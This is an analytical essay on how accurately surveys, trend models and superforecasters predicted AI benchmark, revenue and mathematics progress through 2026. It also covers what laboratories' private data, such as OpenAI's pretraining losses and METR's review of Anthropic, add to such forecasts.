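A statistical model's forecasts had some of the same errors as the survey's. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) fitted a straight line relating leading models' release dates to their Elo ratings, which are based on people's votes between pairs of answers. They then used an S-curve to convert the ratings into benchmark scores.

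In February 2025, this model predicted scores of 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench for the start of 2026. The survey medians were 88% and 62%. Both methods were too high on SWE-bench Verified and much too low on Cybench, which suggests that developers' results in 2025 were surprising largely regardless of the forecasting method.

RE-Bench is an exception. The model predicted 0.73 and the survey median was 1.1, while the actual result was 1.13. The model had no data on how well AI systems would do with more careful setup, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that reasoning models might make its forecasts too low. The more optimistic survey respondents had argued that reasoning models would suit these tasks and that developers would optimize for them. Information from outside the narrow set of public data seems to have helped a lot here. The comparison is inexact, though, because the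 1.13 comes from only five of the seven tasks.

Pimpale and colleagues also tested six versions of their approach on past data. The version they chose had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for leading models. Replacing the release date with training compute raised that error to 19.7 points. They suggest that the release date works well because it reflects both growing compute and better methods. But some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the results provide little evidence about accuracy a year ahead.

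The forecasts' uncertainty ranges were appropriately wide. The best guess for when a model would score 1 on RE-Bench was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A model reached that score about a year before the best guess, but within the interval.

Ho and colleagues ran a longer test using the Epoch Capabilities Index. They extrapolated the index's trend as it stood in September 2024 and found that the extrapolation slightly underestimated the next year's progress. The small error is encouraging because they deliberately chose a difficult starting date, just before reasoning models arrived. But they already knew the outcome when they made the extrapolation.

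A small error on this index can also mean a large error in predicted task horizon. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability rose by 0.35 units a year before a break in April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. A forecaster who used the old rate for one full year of the new trend would be 0.34 units too low. By their conversion formula, the predicted task horizon would then be too short by a factor of 3.5.

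In simulations, the detection method found a doubling of the growth rate within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. A cautious forecaster would therefore have waited for more evidence before switching to the new trend.

### Longer forecasts were usually too slow

In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) made forecasts about threats to humanity and related trends. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to resolve. Three were about AI's results on benchmarks, and a fourth was about when AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Across these four questions, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters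 gave them 9.7%.

The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

Later forecasts also often underestimated the speed of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of these forecasts, including Todd's own. In August 2025, Todd predicted that the record on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The actual record was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

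Coding forecasts went out of date even faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey that closed on December 20, 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was five of fifteen problems, so the score has a standard error of about 12 points. The result is good evidence that the 2026 forecast was too low, though it gives only a rough measure of how far models had advanced.

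The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027, a forecast with a log loss of 2.66 nats.

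*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median expert probability of 60% that AI would solve or substantially help to solve such a problem by 2040. The log loss for that forecast is only 0.51 nats, but the question was easier than Todd's, and a low loss on a question with a distant deadline can hide a large error in timing. If the chance were the same every year, 60% by 2040 would imply only about 14% by the end of 2027, and a loss of about 2 nats on Todd's version.

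Revenue also grew faster than nearly everyone expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress accelerates dramatically, projected $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, while Anthropic had about $65 billion.

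Todd gives two reasons for the errors. In early 2025, it wasn't clear whether the faster growth that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast values halfway between the old and new trends. Todd also underestimated the significance of small gains on a hard benchmark. A rise from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 to the log odds of success, almost as much as a rise from 10% to 20% (0.81) and far more than a rise from 10% to 12% (0.20).

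Scoring forecasts before their deadlines biases the results, however. A forecast for 2030 can be shown to be too slow as soon as a benchmark passes it, but it can't be shown to be too fast until 2030. Any review in October 2026 of forecasts for the end of 2026 and later will therefore find more underestimates than overestimates, even if forecasters make both mistakes equally often. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may still turn out to be too high.

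The underestimates remain after allowing for this bias. The 2022 tournament questions had already resolved, and misses as large as those on FrontierMath and the Millennium Prize Problems would be hard to offset with later overestimates. Forecasters did well on some broader questions. Most correctly expected AI to have little visible effect on GDP or employment by now.

### Different forecasters, same public data

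According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Events that company leaders expected within six months typically took six to eighteen months. But those leaders rarely gave probabilities, so their forecasts can't be scored by log loss. They also had internal evidence, so their better record doesn't show that others used public data badly.

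If we treat the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament as yes/no events, the probabilities reported for each group give an average log loss of 1.55 nats for experts and 2.60 for superforecasters. If this very large gap were reliable, it would mean that most superforecasters had a serious approximation error. But across all 38 questions in the tournament, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

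By spring 2026, superforecasters had come to expect slightly faster progress than experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters expected a model to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037. The earlier gap therefore didn't come from a permanent difference between superforecasters and experts.

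All three groups still seem to have given too little weight to recent growth. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest task horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling time of about 216 days. METR had already published a doubling time of 131 days for growth in the 50% task horizon since 2023. At that rate, the 80% horizon would reach about 5.8 hours by the end of the year, close to Todd's prediction of 6 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The faster trend was public, so at least part of this miss was probably approximation error, although it was reasonable to expect growth to slow.

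Disagreement between experts is evidence of approximation error even before the outcomes are known. Murphy and colleagues found that it accounted for about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Suppose every expert gives a bell curve with the same standard deviation, and the experts' medians also have that standard deviation. The average of the curves then has a log loss at least 0.15 nats lower than the experts' average log loss, whatever the outcome. If the experts all have the same information, their average approximation error is therefore at least 0.15 nats.

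In the tournament, taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Individuals beat neither a no-change forecast nor a simple extrapolation of the trend. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change forecast, but none that it beat the trend extrapolation. These results cover many slow-moving subjects, where simple rules work well, so they don't show that extrapolating trends is the best way to forecast AI.

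*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best forecasting bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on general questions. The professionals led by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. In summer 2026 they led by only 0.26, a margin that could easily be chance. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points. The early gap suggests that the bots were missing something that people could find or infer. The recent near-tie could mean that both teams are close to the best possible accuracy, or that they are equally far below it.

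### Did errors grow with the forecast horizon?

In theory, forecast errors should grow with the forecast horizon, but past forecasts support this only weakly. Errors in the 2025 survey went in both directions, while forecasts for later dates mostly underestimated the speed of progress. A wrong estimate of the growth rate would produce this pattern, because its effect increases with the horizon.

The accuracy of a forecast doesn't depend only on how far ahead it was made. The 2025 survey's year-ahead forecast for FrontierMath was off by less than one point, but Todd's forecast was 62 points too low after thirteen months. Some much older forecasts also held up. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at 32 milestones that 352 AI experts had been asked to date six years earlier, and concludes that their expectations were about right overall.

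These studies used different forecasters, questions and years, so they can't isolate the effect of the horizon. A proper test would have the same people forecast the same quantities at several horizons and repeat this over many years.

There are also far fewer independent outcomes than questions. The spread of reasoning models raised scores in mathematics and coding together, so a forecaster who missed that change would have missed on several benchmarks at once. If n equally variable results all have a correlation of ρ with one another, they contain as much information about average performance as

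n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. With a correlation of 0.5, ten questions are worth 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth less than two. For 25 questions with the 80% signal, the standard deviation of the average gain would rise from 0.11 to 0.40 nats, about twice the ceiling itself.

Successive models can also surprise forecasters. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 were both significantly better than its author expected, and that Opus 4.6 beat expectations again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) likewise found that agentic coding had progressed faster than the group expected over the previous three to five months. The two reports largely describe the same surprise.

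Forecasts for another year therefore add more evidence than extra questions about the same year. If results have a correlation of 0.5 within a year and none between years, ten questions about one year provide as much evidence as 1.8 independent results, while five questions in each of two years provide as much as 3.3. AI Digest and the AI Futures Project have already collected forecasts for a second year. That survey closed on January 25, 2026, and its questions are about the end of the year, so the results will be known within weeks.

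## What laboratories' private data add

An AI laboratory's employee who enters a forecasting survey can use everything the other participants can, plus the company's unreleased results. On average, this private data can improve the employee's forecasts by at most the conditional mutual information between the outcome and the private data, given the public record.

### Measuring the insider's advantage

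In the earlier notation, where Y is the outcome, P the public record and L the private data, the insider's advantage is

I(Y;L|P) = H(Y|P) − H(Y|P,L)

If everything is jointly normal, this is the logarithm of the best forecast's standard deviation without the private data divided by its standard deviation with them. Private data that halve the standard deviation therefore add ln 2, or 0.693 nats, however good the public forecast was.

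The value of a private fact depends on what the public already knows. Suppose an internal report answers a yes/no question with 95% accuracy. It adds 0.49 nats of information for someone whose public information leaves the odds even, but only 0.21 nats for someone who already gives one answer a 90% chance. A private fact can also be worth more when combined with another than it is alone, as in the earlier example of two laboratories choosing release seasons.

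Nobody can estimate this quantity directly for AI, because that would require many forecasts scored with and without the private data. A rougher test is to take the private figures disclosed in late 2026 and consider what they would have added to a forecast made before their release.

### OpenAI's pretraining losses

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses that OpenAI published on November 22, 2026, leaving out one unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the fitting method, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range for it as roughly four to ten.

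The part of the series from before the break would have predicted 2026 poorly. Mowshowitz notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. An employee who extended that trend in January 2026 would have expected a fall of about 0.02 by late November. At the rate after the break, the fall was about 0.12. If the employee's forecast had been a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03, this miss would have added 5.6 nats to its log loss. To do better, the employee would have needed to know about the research going into the next models.

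The measurements have weaknesses too. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. The test text is computer code, so a greater emphasis on code in recent training data could also exaggerate the fall. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against that last objection. It measured losses on code, web text and miscellaneous text for 19 open-weight models, and the choice of text made little difference to the results.

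### Did the public already know?

Writing on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that public facts explain most of the break. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and people who follow the industry knew this. Then a model known as Spud arrived around March 2026, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

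gw also compares the dates. About five or six months seem to separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, while outside estimates put the length of the largest training runs at three to four months. That leaves enough time for OpenAI to fix its pretraining problems, apply two years of ordinary human research, and then scale up in a few possibly overlapping steps, using computing power it had not yet exploited. gw doesn't claim that this account is certainly true, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and thinks METR should have included it.

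The scaling laws make this explanation more plausible. When a loss follows a power law, it falls at a rate roughly proportional to how fast the logarithm of effective compute grows, where effective compute counts better methods as extra compute. If OpenAI's effective compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would have to grow more than 16,000-fold a year for the loss to fall seven times as fast. But if it had been growing only 1.3-fold a year because pretraining had stalled, growth of about 6.3-fold a year would be enough. Slow progress in the earlier period is therefore part of the reason the ratio is as high as seven.

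The speed-up looks smaller when averaged over both periods. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a loss of about 0.91. If OpenAI reached its reported loss of 0.76 around September 2026, the loss fell by an average of about 0.043 a year, roughly twice the rate before the break.

Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on December 4, partly supports gw. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggests the difference is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. We would expect this if OpenAI was catching up, but a real acceleration at Anthropic would need another explanation. The two slopes aren't directly comparable because the companies use different test data.

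gw's argument is much better as an explanation than as evidence that outsiders could have predicted the break. gw wrote it after seeing the losses. Brockman's remark could have told an attentive reader in the spring that pretraining was improving, but not by how much or for how long. In terms of the yes/no example, the public facts may have moved a forecaster from even odds to 90%. Private data would then have added less than they otherwise would, but still something.

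The next year or so should help distinguish a catch-up from a lasting acceleration. OpenAI would go from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months at the recent rate, but in about seventeen months at the average rate since GPT-4. Data on training compute could help sooner, by separating the effect of larger runs from the effect of better methods. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's graph redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis.

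### Loss and capability accelerated at different times

The public capability indices did not change pace at the same times as OpenAI's loss. Epoch AI dates a 90% rise in the growth rate of the record ECI to April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, according to Techkoll, neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index accelerated.

Epoch AI's record scores provide limited support for this. The record rose at 14.7 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro in December, and at 15.1 points a year from then until GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. The second period ends soon after the break in the loss, so METR's later comparison is stronger evidence.

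METR researchers proposed a possible explanation in a note on December 5. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as a reasoning model's intermediate steps. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores even if the loss hardly changes. The balance between lowering the loss and using output tokens better has varied among OpenAI's models, and both indices let models use output tokens flexibly. METR's notes receive less review than its research reports.

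The explanation requires a coincidence. Suppose the ECI rose 15 points a year both before and after the break, with better base models contributing 1 of those points before it and 7 afterwards. The contribution from everything else would then have had to fall from 14 to 8 at about the same time. Other possibilities are that OpenAI's code test overstates the improvement, or that the benefits of a better base model take time to appear in benchmark scores.

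Capability can rise a lot with almost no change in loss, as GPT-4o and o3 show. Ivanov's study suggests how large this effect may be more generally. It used a linear model to predict the ECI of 19 open-weight reasoning models from their release dates and their base models' losses. At a fixed loss, the predicted ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3-point yearly trend for the best open-weight models. Ivanov warns that the result may not transfer to closed models.

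Together, loss and release date accounted for 90% of the variance in those models' ECI scores. To know how much loss adds beyond release date, we also need to know how much of the variance release date accounts for alone. If everything were jointly normal, loss would add 0.80 nats of information if release date alone accounted for 50% of the variance, but only 0.35 if it accounted for 80%. These figures describe existing models, and forecasting future scores would also require forecasting the loss.

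OpenAI's loss series would therefore have been most useful for forecasting future losses and the strength of new base models. It would probably have helped much less with forecasting the next quarter's record ECI. Someone who expected the ECI to follow the loss would have missed the 2024 acceleration and predicted another in 2026 that hasn't appeared.

### What METR learned inside Anthropic

METR had much broader access at Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a team equivalent to 2.5 full-time staff studied internal benchmark and training data and interviewed employees. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the main measure, Anthropic's version of the ECI (the AECI), had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

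METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a ratio of 1.3 or 3. Its graph shows recent growth of about 29 AECI points a year, which at a ratio of 1.9 implies earlier growth of about 15. From that base, ratios of 1.3 and 3 would mean recent growth of 20 and 46 points a year, a wide range even with access to private data. METR also warned that overfitting to benchmarks, or Anthropic's comparatively slow growth in the past, could have inflated its estimate.

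Outsiders could work out a good part of this without the redacted evidence. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redraws METR's published graph with different trend lines. One version follows only Anthropic's largest models and allows for a sudden jump when its Mythos models arrive. Growth is 1.63 times as fast after the jump as before. If the faster growth starts ten weeks later, to give the new models time to affect research, the ratio is 1.69.

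Another commenter, writing in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's assessment came out, argues that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 is visible in the ordinary public ECI, without the AECI. If so, the private data added precision, but outsiders could already have known that the trend had changed.

The cause is harder to establish from outside. METR estimated that AI assistance might account for about 80% of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty. OpenAI's models had a similar, roughly twofold acceleration in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's may have had the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning, at a later date. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Anthropic could still have changed how it used its compute.

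Which explanation is right matters more for longer forecasts. If Anthropic's acceleration was a one-time step, the AECI might keep rising by 29 points a year and gain 87 points over three years. If feedback from AI research steadily raised that growth rate by 14.5 points a year every year, the AECI would gain 36 points in one year, only 7 more than without feedback, but 152 points in three years.

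Private data could help settle this, but haven't yet. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. dprkay notes that METR's report gives one researcher's preferred explanation only as "[redacted non-AI factor]". Some staff gave estimates as high as 12 times in informal internal polls, but METR gave these little weight because respondents hadn't thought about them for long.

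Private data can make more accurate forecasts possible, but insiders' actual forecasts can still fall far short of what the data allows. For example, events that company leaders forecast have often happened later than they expected.

Data from one laboratory can also change how we interpret another's. OpenAI published figures showing that its researchers' use of AI tokens had grown about tenfold since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion about Anthropic, since the two companies' best models are close in capability. The evidence is fairly weak, because a shortage of computing power could limit the number of experiments while AI helps researchers choose better ones, and the two companies may use AI differently.

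### Earlier knowledge and better knowledge

Some private data only give insiders a head start. A laboratory may know a model's benchmark scores months before it releases the model, but outsiders know them too once they are public. Other private data, such as the results of failed experiments, may never become public and can give insiders a better understanding of the process that produces the scores.

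The two kinds of advantage change in opposite directions as the forecast horizon lengthens. In the earlier trend example, outsiders have eight quarters of data on a series with a fixed but unknown growth rate. One insider sees the next quarter's figure early, and another sees no new figures but knows the growth rate exactly. The table gives the conditional mutual information for each insider.

| Forecast horizon | Seeing one quarter early (nats) | Knowing the growth rate (nats) |
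|---|---|---|
| 2 quarters | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 4 quarters | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 8 quarters | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 20 quarters | 0.08 | 0.59 |

The head start helps most at short horizons. The first insider already knows the result one quarter ahead. For a forecast five years ahead, one more quarter of data adds little to the record, and nineteen quarters of shocks are still unknown. Knowing the growth rate becomes more valuable at longer horizons because an error in it accumulates every quarter.

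This second advantage eventually fades if growth can change, because even a laboratory that understands its current methods perfectly can't know which methods it will use in five years. With the wandering growth rate used earlier, knowing current growth exactly adds 0.14 nats at four quarters, 0.16 at eight and 0.12 at twenty.

OpenAI saw its losses unusually long before the public did, publishing them about nine months after the estimated date of the break. Its staff couldn't have recognised the new trend in February, though, because a change of slope becomes clear only after several models. The head start may be much shorter for benchmark scores. dprkay found that two internal models on METR's graph differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 AECI points from public models with the same dates, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate.

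Experiments on research methods are a better candidate for lasting private knowledge. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes data that companies could publish. The question is whether AI could keep accelerating its own development through better software alone, with a fixed supply of chips. In many models of this process, the answer depends on

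r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Above a threshold of 1, each round of improvement makes the next one faster. Below 1, progress slows down.

The estimate of r depends on how a company measures efficiency. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. But some methods work better at larger scale. If the company also trained a model using the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ operations, it might find that the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match it, a gain of only 2.5-fold.

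In logarithms, the second gain is 24% smaller. This would lower an estimated r from 1.2 to 0.91, taking it below the threshold. Davidson guesses that the correction is small in practice because companies probably measure their progress every few months. Outsiders can never check this from release dates and benchmark scores, so the comparison at fixed compute would give them information they couldn't get by waiting.

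### When private data become public

If a laboratory publishes part of its private data, D, the public ceiling rises by I(Y;D|P) and the insider's advantage falls by the same amount. For example, if all the private data would add 0.30 nats and the published part adds 0.20, insiders keep an advantage of 0.10 nats.

Disclosures can follow one another quickly. According to Mowshowitz, after OpenAI published its losses, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin guessed, without inside information, that METR's unredacted report contained the equivalent figures for Anthropic. Within two weeks of OpenAI's post, Anthropic published its own loss curve, which improved the public record whether or not Calvin was right.

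Publication may itself affect the outcome, which this calculation doesn't account for. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's losses give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", and competitors might change their plans in response. Pachocki also hopes that laboratories will agree on common limits based partly on loss, and commit not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

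Under such limits, forecasters would have more data on loss, but they could no longer assume that its past relationship with capability still held. Lorica summarises Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the wait to find better training methods. If Ivanov's result held for closed models, a cap on loss would at most roughly halve the speed of progress.
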